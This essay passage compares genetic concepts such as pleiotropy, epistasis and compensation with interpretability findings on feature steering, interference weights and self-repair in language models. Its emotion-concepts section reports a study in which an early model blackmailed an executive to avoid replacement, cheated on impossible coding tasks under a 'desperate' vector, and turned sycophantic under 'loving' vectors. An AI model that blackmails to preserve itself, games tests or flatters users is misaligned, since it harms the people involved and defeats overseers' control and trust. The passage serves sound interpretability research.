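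Training has no good counterpart to this. A useful feature with a large effect lowers the loss, so training tends to strengthen it. The nearest thing is weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights. It penalizes one weight of 1 a hundred times as much as a hundred weights of 0.01 combined. But weight decay penalizes large weights whether their effects are good or bad, and it does not make the features that depend on them rare. So a researcher has less reason than a geneticist to expect the most important components to be hard to find.

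The third cause, dense connections, has the clearest counterpart. When the features of two layers are in superposition, the connections between them also have to share space. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the resulting unwanted connections "interference weights". Three directions 120 degrees apart, as in the small SAE example, are enough to produce them. If a network writes three features along these directions and reads them back the same way, each feature has an intended connection of 1 to itself and an unwanted connection of −0.5 to each of the other two.

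Their first experiment used a small network that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The network needs only the 100 connections that link each feature to itself, but it also has 9,900 unwanted connections between different features. If every feature's direction has length 1, simple geometry shows that the unwanted connections have a typical size of 0.2 or more. They trained the network twice from different random starts. The wanted connections were clearly positive both times, but the unwanted ones in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a second experiment, with a more complicated pattern of wanted connections, some unwanted connections were as large as the wanted ones, so discarding small connections would not have separated the two.

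In principle, researchers can tell them apart by removing each connection and checking whether the network performs worse. This is not feasible for a large model, because 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues say attribution graphs, which examine one prompt at a time, were designed largely to avoid this problem. They also stress that their results are preliminary.

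Interference weights resemble the links from peripheral genes because both can be side effects of shared machinery. A peripheral gene may do a useful job elsewhere in the cell and slightly affect a core gene only because the two belong to the same regulatory network. How much these side effects add up to is an open question. In the omnigenic model, they account for most of the heritability. In a trained network, interference usually makes predictions worse, so there is pressure during training to keep its total effect small.

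Some experimental evidence suggests that dense connections lengthen the list. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. It then removed everything that a simple task did not need, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The models were small and the tasks easy, but the experiment directly changed the proposed cause, the density of connections, which geneticists cannot do with a human's regulatory network.

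## One gene or feature with many effects

The lists of genes behind different traits overlap heavily. For example, mutations in the CFTR gene cause the lung disease of cystic fibrosis and also make most men with the disease infertile. Geneticists call one gene's influence on several traits pleiotropy. But a stretch of DNA can also appear on the lists for two traits by coincidence, so geneticists have had to work out the cause of each overlap. Anyone who hopes to change one behavior of a model by changing one feature has the same problem.

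### Separate effects, chains and coincidences

In horizontal pleiotropy, a gene affects two traits separately. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, gives the example of CRYAB, which is active in both the eye and the heart. Mutations that cut its protein short can lead to cataracts and a weak, enlarged heart, but neither condition causes the other.

In vertical pleiotropy, one effect causes the next. The standard example is sickle-cell disease, which begins with a change to one DNA letter in a gene for hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. When the altered hemoglobin gives up its oxygen, its molecules stick together in long fibers. The fibers bend the cell into a sickle shape, and sickle-shaped cells block narrow blood vessels. The tissue beyond a blockage runs short of oxygen, which can cause severe pain, a stroke or lasting damage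 to the kidneys. A treatment that stopped the hemoglobin from sticking together would prevent nearly all of these seemingly unrelated symptoms.

A causal chain can also branch into separate effects. People with phenylketonuria lack a working enzyme for breaking down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins in food. *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins in Health and Disease* attributes both the mental and the physical symptoms to the loss of this one chemical activity. Without treatment, phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain. It also interferes with pigment production, so patients often have unusually fair skin and hair. Neither the brain damage nor the fair coloring causes the other, but a diet low in phenylalanine largely prevents both.

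Associations with two traits can overlap by coincidence because of linkage disequilibrium. If one variant affects blood pressure and its neighbor affects height, a GWAS of each trait will find the same region. Geneticists call such an overlap statistical pleiotropy until they know whether a single variant causes both associations.

Researchers can check whether a variant causes one effect through another, or causes the two separately, by measuring how much of one effect the other accounts for. Suppose a variant raises the risk of high blood pressure by 10 percentage points and shortens life by an average of one year, and high blood pressure shortens life by five years. The added risk of high blood pressure accounts for 0.10 × 5, or half a year, of that loss, so the variant must cause the rest in another way. Among people with the same blood pressure, the variant would still shorten life by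 half a year. Real data are harder to interpret because people with high and normal blood pressure also differ in many other ways.

*Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* used genetically identical yeast cells, whose shapes still vary a little. If two measurements rise and fall together among these cells, a variant that changes one should also change the other. The experiment found plenty of both vertical and horizontal pleiotropy. Zhang objects that different mutations can affect the same two traits in different ways, so a correlation between the traits doesn't reveal how a particular mutation affects them.

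### One job with many uses

A gene can also have many effects, either because its product does several jobs or because many processes rely on the same job. Albumin, a protein in blood, does several jobs, including binding fatty acids and taking part in the oxidation of nitric oxide. The product of the yeast gene HIS7 carries out one chemical reaction, which the cell needs to make both an amino acid and some of the building blocks of DNA.

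A gene with many effects seems more often to have one function that many processes use than to have several functions. In 2006 Xionglei He and Zhang compared yeast genes that matter in many environments with genes that matter in few. The two groups had similar numbers of molecular functions, but the first group took part in more biological processes. *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* found the same pattern in a simulation of bacterial metabolism. Deleting the gene for one enzyme, which carries out two reactions, reduced the production of 18 cell components. Blocking only one of the reactions still reduced 16 of them, and blocking only the other reduced 10. Splitting this gene into two genes with one reaction each would therefore have left two highly pleiotropic genes.

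### Few strong effects, perhaps many weak ones

Pleiotropy is very common in humans. In 2019 Kyoko Watanabe and colleagues analyzed large GWAS of 558 traits. Regions associated with at least one trait covered more than half of the genome, and 90% of those regions overlapped with regions for several traits. But Zhang reports that among genes with any association, the typical gene was associated with only 5 traits, and the typical variant with only 2. The two most pleiotropic genes, TNXB and ATF6B, were each associated with 123. They are neighbors in a part of the genome with unusually strong linkage disequilibrium, so other nearby genes probably cause some of their associations.

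Experiments that disable one gene at a time avoid this problem. In 2010 Zhi Wang, Ben-Yang Liao and Zhang brought together data from several species:

| Organism | Traits measured | Traits that the typical gene affected |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 279 measurements of cell shape | 7 |
| Nematode worm | 44 traits of the early embryo | 4 |
| Mouse | 308 traits of anatomy and physiology | 6 |

The effects were also modular, meaning that groups of genes tended to affect the same groups of traits. To test this, the researchers linked each gene to the traits it affected, then shuffled the links at random while keeping the number of links for each gene and each trait the same. The real links were more clustered than the shuffled ones by dozens of standard deviations. Some of this clustering is unavoidable, because a list of traits may include closely related ones, such as the lengths of the left and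 right arms. Zhang also notes that in mice, humans, yeast and a small plant, genes or variants that affect more traits tend to affect each one more strongly.

Many theorists have instead assumed universal pleiotropy, in which every mutation affects every trait. Günter Wagner and Zhang objected in 2012 that no experiment could refute this, because its defenders can always say the missing effects were too small to detect. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* also concludes that recent studies favor modular pleiotropy. But *HOPS* found that horizontal pleiotropy is widespread in the human genome, mostly from variants whose effects are too weak to pass the GWAS threshold.

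Both views may be right. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* points out that a mutation could affect every trait and still have its larger effects concentrated in one module. For someone who wants to alter a single trait, knowing how large the side effects are is more useful than knowing whether there are any.

Natural selection may partly explain the modularity. A random mutation that changes many traits will probably make at least one of them worse, so mutations with narrow effects are more likely to survive. In *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, simulated networks became more complex by accumulating mutations with narrow effects, and 1,296 of 1,368 networks were more modular than expected by chance.

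Training puts less pressure on a neural network to become modular in this way. It changes all the weights together, so it can make a change that would be harmful by itself if other changes cancel the harm. We therefore can't assume that features have narrow effects just because most genes have few strong effects.

### Mixed responses and mixed effects

In networks, the closest counterpart to pleiotropy is an off-target effect, in which changing a feature with one clear meaning also alters seemingly unrelated behavior. This is distinct from polysemanticity, which *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* paired with pleiotropy, because a unit can have either problem without the other.

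Researchers developed SAEs largely to deal with polysemanticity. An SAE can replace a neuron that responds to both Korean text and academic citations with a separate feature for each. This also separates some effects, since a researcher can then ablate the citation feature without disrupting the model's Korean. But SAEs are usually trained without regard to what later layers do with a feature, so every feature could respond to exactly one concept and some could still have dozens of effects.

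If features resemble the breeder's combinations of variants more than they resemble genes, off-target effects should be rare.

### Steering features for social bias

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues measured the off-target effects of steering. They chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and steered each one at strengths from −20 to 20. They then gave the steered model multiple-choice tests, including one on nine kinds of social bias, others on opinions about abortion and immigration, and two on general and biomedical knowledge. Because they ran every test on every feature, they could detect effects they would not have expected from the features' labels.

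For all 29 features, steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply at more extreme strengths. Even within this range, some features had large off-target effects. Raising a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigration changed those answers by only 3.9%. The abortion feature did not seem to be active on text about immigration, so looking at what activated it would not have revealed this effect.

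Some broad effects were welcome. Raising a feature for considering multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. Age bias fell by 17% and disability bias by 7%.

Durmus and colleagues studied only 29 features out of millions, and they chose features related to sensitive subjects, so we can't infer from their results how common off-target effects are. They sampled only ten answers per question, which made the scores noisy. They also steered the model while it was processing the question, which in some cases may have changed how it interpreted the question.

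The abortion feature might have affected answers about immigration for at least three reasons. Its direction might include a component for conservative politics in general, just as the entry for "short" included a component for beginning with S. Its direction might overlap slightly with an unrelated one for immigration, which would be interference. Or the feature might represent exactly what its label suggests, and later layers might use it as evidence that the speaker is conservative, which would then affect the answers about immigration. This last possibility is a chain of effects, as in sickle-cell disease.

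One of their preliminary experiments supports the chain explanation. When they used written prompts to shift the model's answers on abortion and immigration, the side effects were comparable to those of steering. A prompt doesn't use the dictionary, so flaws in the dictionary can't explain its side effects. The model may have learned that opinions on the two subjects tend to go together, which is useful for predicting what people write.

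Later work has found similar problems. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), strengthening a feature for refusing requests also made the model refuse safe ones and lowered its scores on general benchmarks. *Mind the coherence gap*, a forum post that compares Goodfire's steering tool with ordinary prompting, found that it was hard to keep the text coherent when steering. Incoherence is weaker evidence of pleiotropy than a shift in opinions about immigration, because a large enough push in almost any direction would probably disrupt the model.

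The remedy, from *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), is to measure the side effects and then cancel them. The method fits a linear model:

y = Ms + b

Here s is a vector that researchers add to the activations, and y is the resulting change in each feature's activity in the text the model then writes. Researchers estimate M and b from trials with many vectors, then choose an s that raises the target feature while changing the others as little as possible. Suppose one vector raises the target by 1 and an unwanted feature by 0.5, while another raises only the unwanted feature, by 1. Adding the first vector and subtracting half of the second raises the target alone. Breeders do much the same when they select variants whose side effects cancel out. The cancellation doesn't make the gene or feature any less pleiotropic, and it may fail on text unlike that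 in the trials.

### Emotion concepts

The best evidence that one representation can shape many behaviors comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, another of Anthropic's commercial models, and computed a vector for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", rather than using dictionary entries. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about the emotion without using the word. They then averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

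The emotion vectors responded to meaning rather than to particular words. For instance, when a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the dose from a safe amount to a dangerous one changed the vectors' activity.

The researchers then steered the model with these vectors. In one test, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one recognized the test too often. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation size raised the rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to zero.

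Another test consisted of seven programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. Raising the "desperate" vector from −10% to 10% of the typical activation size increased the share of attempts in which the model cheated from about 5% to about 70%. Raising the "calm" vector over the same range reduced that share from about 65% to about 10%. In some cases, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating even though nothing in the model's writing sounded desperate.

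Adding the calm vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't. Adding the "happy" or "loving" vector did the same. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but with the "loving" vector added it called the paintings "a profound gift". Subtracting these vectors made the model harsher. Geneticists use the term antagonistic pleiotropy when a mutation improves one trait but worsens another, for example by making an animal mature earlier but have fewer young.

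These effects probably come from the reuse of a general concept. Vectors from the user's turns in a conversation were very similar to vectors from the assistant's turns, and replacing the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. So the model seems to use nearly the same representation of desperation whichever character is speaking. This makes sense because the network learned to predict human writing, in which desperate people do many different things that calm people would not.

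But the "desperate" vector is an average over many stories, so it may combine several distinct features. Perhaps one, such as urgency, leads to cheating, and another, such as fear of being replaced, leads to blackmail. General unpleasantness is not enough to explain the blackmail, since adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced it. Sofroniew and colleagues could test whether different features cause the two behaviors by splitting the "desperate" vector into dictionary features and steering with each one separately. If a single feature increased both behaviors, that would be strong evidence of reuse.

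Even then, someone could argue that blackmail and cheating are one trait, a willingness to break rules under pressure, though this is harder to argue for blackmail and flattery. Geneticists have the same difficulty deciding whether the lengths of a person's left and right arms count as two traits.

### What a better dictionary could remove

A better dictionary could remove off-target effects that come from mixed features. If the abortion feature contains a component for conservative politics, separating the two would let researchers steer one without the other. This resembles statistical pleiotropy, in which geneticists with better data can assign two associations to two different variants. A larger dictionary won't necessarily help, since absorption tends to be more common in larger ones. Durmus and colleagues suggested that one might reduce off-target effects, but they didn't test this.

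Interference would remain even with a perfect dictionary, because it comes from the way the network itself stores concepts. Suppose that two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.1, and that a later unit responds only to signals of at least 0.3 along the second direction. Steering with the first concept at strength 1 adds only 0.1 along the second direction, so the unit doesn't respond. At strength 10, it adds 1, and the unit responds as if the second concept were present. Researchers can avoid this kind of side effect by steering at a lower strength.

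Chains would remain too, but a better dictionary would make them easier to find. To test whether the abortion feature affects immigration answers through an inference that the speaker is conservative, researchers could raise that feature while holding the features for conservative politics at their usual values. If the effect disappeared, it must have come through those features. This is like comparing people with the same blood pressure, but much more reliable because the researchers set the intermediate value themselves.

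The reuse of a concept is the hardest to remove, because it would remain even in an accurate dictionary. If several later computations depend on the same representation of calm, the dictionary should have one feature for it, and changing that feature should affect all of them. Suppose one of those computations turns calm into flattery. A developer who wanted the model to stay calm during a frustrating programming task without flattering its users could not achieve this by steering the feature everywhere. They would have to change that later computation, or steer the model only while it was programming.

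## Effects that depend on context and background

The same mutation can kill one organism and leave another unharmed. Its effect may depend on the environment or on which versions of other genes are present. Geneticists call dependence on other genes epistasis. A feature's background is the rest of the prompt and the other active features, so removing the feature may have different effects on different prompts.

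### Carriers who stay healthy

The penetrance of a variant is the share of its carriers who develop the trait. It is nearly 100% for the Huntington's mutation, but only about 70% of women with a harmful BRCA1 mutation develop breast cancer by age 80. *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a review of changes in gene activity, describes the Resilience Project, which searched for people who carried a mutation for a severe inherited disease but showed no sign of it. In 2016 its researchers reported 13 such adults among 589,306 people. They could not contact these adults again to rule out mistakes in the samples or records, so the true number may be smaller.

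Incomplete penetrance can occur without genes interacting. Suppose a disease appears when the sum of many small risks exceeds 2, and that this sum follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of people would fall ill. Among carriers of a variant that adds 1.5 to the sum, 31% would fall ill and 69% would stay healthy, even though the variant adds the same amount to each carrier's sum.

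A language model's answers involve a similar threshold. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If it always chooses the token with the highest logit, ablating a feature that adds 1 to the right answer's logit changes the answer only on prompts where the right answer led by less than 1. A researcher who counts changed answers could conclude that the feature works on some prompts and not others, even though it had the same effect on the logit in every prompt. Network researchers can avoid this mistake by looking at the logits, but geneticists usually see only who falls ill.

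### Essential in one strain but not another

True dependence on other genes is easiest to show in yeast. Dowell, Ryan and colleagues (*Genotype to Phenotype*, 2010) compared two strains whose genomes differ about as much as those of two people. They deleted about 5,100 genes one at a time in one strain and compared the results with the same deletions in the other. Both strains needed 894 of the genes to survive. Another 44 were essential only in the first strain, and 13 only in the second.

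They then took 18 genes that only the first strain needed, crossed the strains, and counted how many of the offspring without the gene survived. If survival depended on one other gene, about half of them would inherit the version they needed. If it required particular versions of two separately inherited genes, only a quarter would live. In all 18 cases, the counts suggested that survival depended on at least two other genes, and usually more.

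Later experiments confirm that background matters, but differ on how often and why. *Transposon insertional mutagenesis of diverse yeast strains suggests coordinated gene essentiality polymorphisms* found 567 genes that were essential in some of 16 strains but not in others. Two strains differed in 136 genes on average, so Dowell and colleagues' total of 57 looks unusually low, perhaps because they used a different method. For 149 of 580 essential genes, *Natural variants suppress mutations in hundreds of essential genes* (2021) found at least one strain, out of ten, whose background could suppress the harm from mutations. But some of those mutations may have left the gene partly working, which would make the mutations easier to survive. *The modifiers that cause changes in gene essentiality* (2026) used complete deletions and found 39 such genes among 18 natural strains. *Protocol for mapping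 gene essentiality changes in yeast* gives the number of genes tested as roughly 800.

In the last two experiments, a single other gene usually explained the difference, whereas Dowell and colleagues always found several. Both results could be right, because the experiments started with different kinds of genes. The newer experiments looked for strains that can do without genes the standard laboratory strain needs, while the standard strain can do without Dowell and colleagues' 18 genes. *Genetic Background and Gene Essentiality* found a similar dependence on background in worms, where 45 of 175 genes that researchers had classed as nonessential were essential in at least one of three wild strains.

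### Why interacting genes can look additive

Geneticists do surprisingly well with a model that only adds up separate effects, given how much genes interact. Suppose a trait rises by 1 only in individuals who have both allele A and allele B, and that each individual has a single copy of the genome, as some yeast cells do. In a population where 90% of individuals have B, gaining A raises the trait in 90% of cases, so A's average effect is 0.9. Where only 10% have B, it is 0.1. A GWAS in either population would give one effect size for A, and no one could tell from that number alone that A does nothing without B.

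The additive model can also explain most of the variance in such a trait. Suppose that A and B occur independently, with frequencies p and q. The total variance is pq(1 − pq). The additive model accounts for p(1 − p)q² through A and q(1 − q)p² through B, which leaves p(1 − p)q(1 − q) for the interaction.

| Frequency of both alleles | Total variance | Share the additive model explains |
|---|---|---|
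| 0.9 | 0.154 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 18% |

The additive model fails badly only when both alleles are rare, but then hardly anyone has both, so the trait barely varies. If a trait depended on one pair of common alleles and one pair of rare ones, as in the first and last rows, the model would still explain 90% of its variance.

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, showed that something similar holds for many kinds of interaction. They assumed that most alleles are either rare or nearly universal, as expected if new mutations appear occasionally and spread or vanish by chance. In one of their models, two genes interact so strongly that none of the variance is additive when all alleles are equally common. With the more realistic frequencies and a population of 1,000, 92% of the variance is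 additive. One exception is a trait that has the same value in everyone except people who inherit two copies of one particular allele at each of 100 genes. Almost none of the variance in such a trait is additive, but relatives would also hardly resemble each other in it, and for most traits they do.

Hill and colleagues also averaged the results of Australian twin studies of 86 traits. The average correlation was 0.58 between identical twins and 0.29 between non-identical twins, who share half as much of the varying DNA. Additive effects would produce this two-to-one ratio. Interactions would raise the ratio and a shared family environment would lower it, but Hill and colleagues thought the two were unlikely to cancel out.

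Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013) disagreed in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*. They argued that most of the genetic variance that persists under natural selection is non-additive, and that the additive variance geneticists measure is probably a by-product of it. They also showed that interactions are easy to miss, because the evidence for them fades quickly when the measured variants are imperfect proxies for the causal ones. Both sides accept that genes interact, but they disagree about how much of the variance comes from interactions. *Open problems in human trait genetics* calls interaction between molecules biological epistasis and departure from the additive model in a population statistical epistasis. Biological epistasis can be widespread even when statistical epistasis is small.

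This reason for trusting the additive model doesn't carry over to features. The allele that matters in an interaction may be the common version or the rare one, but nearly every feature in a sparse dictionary is active on only a small share of tokens. Suppose two features are each active on one token in 1,000, independently of each other, and the output changes only when both are active. An additive model would explain about 0.2% of the variance in the output. The real problem is probably less severe, because features for related concepts are active together much more often than chance would predict. Still, researchers can't assume that average effects will work as well for features as they do for genes.

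### Polygenic scores in other populations

A polygenic score predicts a person's trait by multiplying their allele counts by effect sizes from a GWAS and adding up the results. If average effects differ between populations, as A's did, a score should predict less well outside the population where geneticists estimated the effects. In 2019 Alicia Martin and colleagues tested this with 17 traits in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, using effect sizes from people of European ancestry. On average, the scores were 37% less accurate in people of South Asian ancestry than in people of European ancestry, 50% less accurate in people of East Asian ancestry and 78% less accurate in people of African ancestry.

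Genetic predictions probably lose accuracy across populations mainly because variant frequencies and linkage disequilibrium (the correlation between nearby variants) differ, rather than because genes interact. A variant with the same effect in two populations explains about a fifth as much variance where its frequency is 0.05 as where it is 0.5. And a variant that is a good proxy for its neighbor in Europeans may be a poor one elsewhere. In 2020 Ying Wang and colleagues estimated that these two differences account for 70% to 80% of the accuracy lost between people of European and African ancestry for traits such as body mass index. In 2023 Kangcheng Hou and colleagues studied people with both African and European ancestors, and compared each variant's effect on DNA inherited from African ancestors with its effect on DNA inherited from European ancestors. Across 38 traits, the average correlation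 between the effects was 0.95.

Environment and social conditions also affect how accurate a polygenic score is. In 2020 Hakhamanesh Mostafavi and colleagues found that accuracy can vary with age, sex or socioeconomic status even among people of similar ancestry. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* later found that a person's genetic distance from the original sample was a poor guide to the error in their prediction, and that socioeconomic measures were about as good a guide.

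A feature could also become a worse predictor on unfamiliar text without any change in its effect, because it is rarer there or occurs with different features. To find out whether the effect itself has changed, a researcher has to remove the feature in many contexts and compare the results.

### One feature removed from many prompts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran this experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). They used three SAEs from the same middle layer, each with about 65,000 entries. One was the ReLU design with a sparsity penalty, one (TopK) kept only the entries with the largest activations, and one (Matryoshka) also had to reconstruct activations from smaller portions of its dictionary.

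On each prompt, they ran the later layers twice, first on the SAE's reconstruction and then on the same reconstruction without the feature. The effect is the difference between the two sets of logits, with one number for each token in the vocabulary. Removing the feature always changes the activation along the same direction, dᵢ. So if the effect's direction varies between prompts, the cause must be how the later layers combine the feature with the rest of the prompt, which closely parallels epistasis.

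They collected up to 64 effects for each feature, scaled each one to length 1, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. A feature counted as having a single direction if the average was at least 0.8. A feature with half its effects in one direction and half in a perpendicular direction would average about 0.5 and fail. They then tested for other patterns, such as two opposite directions, several distinct ones, or effects that vary within only a few dimensions.

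Hoang and colleagues chose two kinds of feature. The first came from a method that looks for the features needed to change a fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about the city's language. The researchers expected these features to have stable effects because the information is the same in every context.

The second sort came from four tasks that required the model to use information in the prompt. It had to repeat the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt, give the label that the prompt had attached to certain trigger words, apply rules about invented categories ("every storpist is a stopin"), or translate words after a few examples. Hoang and colleagues kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. Removing nine of these features together in the TopK dictionary reduced accuracy on the trigger-word task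 from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity reduced it only to 93.6% on average.

| Features | Number tested | One direction | A few dimensions | Opposite or several directions | Diffuse | No defined pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 12 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Facts, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 11 | 277 | 441 |
| Facts, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 3 | 452 | 759 |
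| Prompt-based tasks, all three | 239 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 74 | 159 |

Consistent effects were rare, occurring in at most 1.2% of the fact features in any dictionary. Fact features more often had effects confined to a few dimensions. It makes sense that the task features have no fixed direction, because a feature can serve the same function while its effect on the output changes completely between prompts. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word should raise the logit of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another.

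The 239 task features include 57 from the translation task, which also relies on facts the model has memorized, and a feature that appears in two tasks counts twice. Many more candidate fact features were dropped because they had fewer than eight usable prompts. In most rows, the largest group consists of features with no defined pattern. Those features failed the single-direction test, but Hoang and colleagues warn against assuming that their effects are diffuse or otherwise resemble those of the features with a defined pattern.

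The test is also strict, because it compares effects over the entire vocabulary. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the logit of "France" by 3 on every prompt and also shifts 100 unrelated tokens by 0.5 each, up or down at random on each prompt. The effect on "France" is always the same, but the average similarity between prompts is 9/34, or about 0.26. A feature can therefore fail the test and still be a reliable way to control one answer. The results show that a single list of logit changes rarely describes what a feature does, at least at one layer of one small model.

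FEGA is more like following one gene's effects through different cells of the same body than like comparing yeast strains, because the model's weights were the same on every prompt. Researchers could match the yeast comparison more closely by removing the same direction from several adapted copies of a model and using the same prompt for each.

### Steering that works on average

Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior, also have effects that vary with the input. Researchers usually compute one by subtracting the average activation on examples without some behavior from the average on examples with it. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for dozens of behaviors on multiple-choice questions. For most behaviors, the average effect was in the intended direction, but the size of the effect varied greatly from question to question.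 For some behaviors, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the intended answer was option A or option B.

A steering vector's average effect can hide variation across prompts, just as A's average effect hides its dependence on B. If a vector raises a logit by 2 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its average effect is an increase of 1.1. In 2025 Joschka Braun and colleagues found a way to predict some of these failures. They measured the difference in activations for each pair of examples used to build a vector. The vector steered the model more effectively when those differences pointed in similar directions. When they didn't, the behavior probably had no single direction for the vector to capture.

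These vectors weren't SAE dictionary features, so the results don't show how often steering with those features backfires. But they give developers good reason to report the spread of effects and the share of prompts on which steering backfires, along with the average.

### Compensation for damage

Removing one part of a system sometimes has little effect because the rest of the system makes up for it. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, studied egfl7, a gene involved in blood vessel growth. Blocking production of its protein in zebrafish embryos caused severe vessel defects, but nearly all the fish looked normal when a mutation broke the gene itself.

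One explanation was that the blocking molecule is toxic. The researchers tested this by injecting it into embryos, a quarter of which should have had two broken copies of the gene. Embryos with two broken copies lacked the molecule's proper target, so any defects in them would be a sign of toxicity. At a low dose, only 1 of the 42 embryos with defects had two broken copies, when about 10 would be expected if the mutation made no difference, so toxicity was not the main explanation. Related genes called emilins were more active in the mutants, but not in the embryos with the blocked protein. Adding emilin messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy of a gene from which a cell makes protein, prevented the defects in many of the embryos injected with the blocking molecule.

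El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, found that this response starts when the cell breaks down faulty mRNA, which many mutations produce. The response disappeared when the researchers interfered with this breakdown, and injecting unstable mRNA into normal embryos was enough to start it. Supplying normal mRNA for the gene didn't stop the response, so the missing protein isn't the trigger. The researchers also made fish that lacked the whole egfl7 gene and so produced no mRNA from it. These fish had pronounced blood vessel defects, although they had lost no more of the protein's function than the healthy-looking mutants had.

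Researchers have since reported the same kind of compensation in species from worms to humans, according to *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, though they still debate exactly what triggers it. But *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* found no sign of this compensation in wild yeast. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* notes that when breaking a gene and blocking it give different results in zebrafish, the blocking molecule is often the cause.

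Language models also compensate for missing parts, which researchers call self-repair. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported an early example in GPT-2 small in 2022. To complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to copy the name "Mary", and a few attention heads do most of the copying. When the researchers removed those heads, the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little took over.

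In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar behavior in a model with 7 billion parameters. After they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the right answer. They also found that some late layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, lowered it less when the token's lead was smaller. The model was trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, so that kind of training can't explain the compensation. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly between prompts, with later layers more than making up for the loss on some.

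Rushing and Nanda traced part of this recovery to the way a model rescales its final activation to a standard length before computing its logits. Suppose the activation is 3 in the direction of the right answer and 4 in a perpendicular direction. Its length is then 5, and rescaling it to length 1 makes the answer component 3/5, or 0.6. If a head that contributed 1 of the 3 is removed, the length drops to 4.47, so the rescaled component is 2/4.47, or about 0.45. Had the length stayed at 5, the component would have fallen to 2/5, or 0.4. Rescaling therefore restores about a quarter of the loss in this example. In their experiments, it could restore up to about 30%.

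Because of self-repair and the zebrafish response, a harmless removal doesn't prove that a component does nothing, but the two mechanisms are quite different. The zebrafish cells react to the remains of a faulty gene by changing how active other genes are. A network has no separate response to damage, and its weights don't change. Its later layers apply the same operations to a different input, much as a thermostat runs the heating longer if someone opens a window. Ordinary feedback between proteins is therefore a closer biological match than the zebrafish response. Network researchers can also prevent the compensation by holding all the later components at their original values while they remove one.

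### Removing two components at once

When components back each other up, their separate effects don't add up to their joint effect. If E(A) is the loss from removing A, and E(A, B) is the loss from removing both A and B, the interaction between them is:

I = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

Suppose a model scores 1 if either of two heads works and 0 if neither does. Removing one head doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 1. The interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is therefore 1. If the model instead scores 1 only when both heads work, removing one or both lowers the score by 1, so the interaction is −1. Researchers often rank components by the effect of removing or replacing each one separately. In the first case, this puts both heads at the bottom of the list, even though removing the pair lowers the score to 0. In the second, the separate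 effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

The measured effect of a component can also depend on whether researchers remove it or supply it, as with the sentiment neuron. In activation patching, they often start with a prompt on which the model fails and copy in one component's activation from a prompt on which the model succeeds. In the first example, restoring either head would bring back the full score. Removing a head and restoring it test its effect against different backgrounds, much as deleting the same gene in two yeast strains does.

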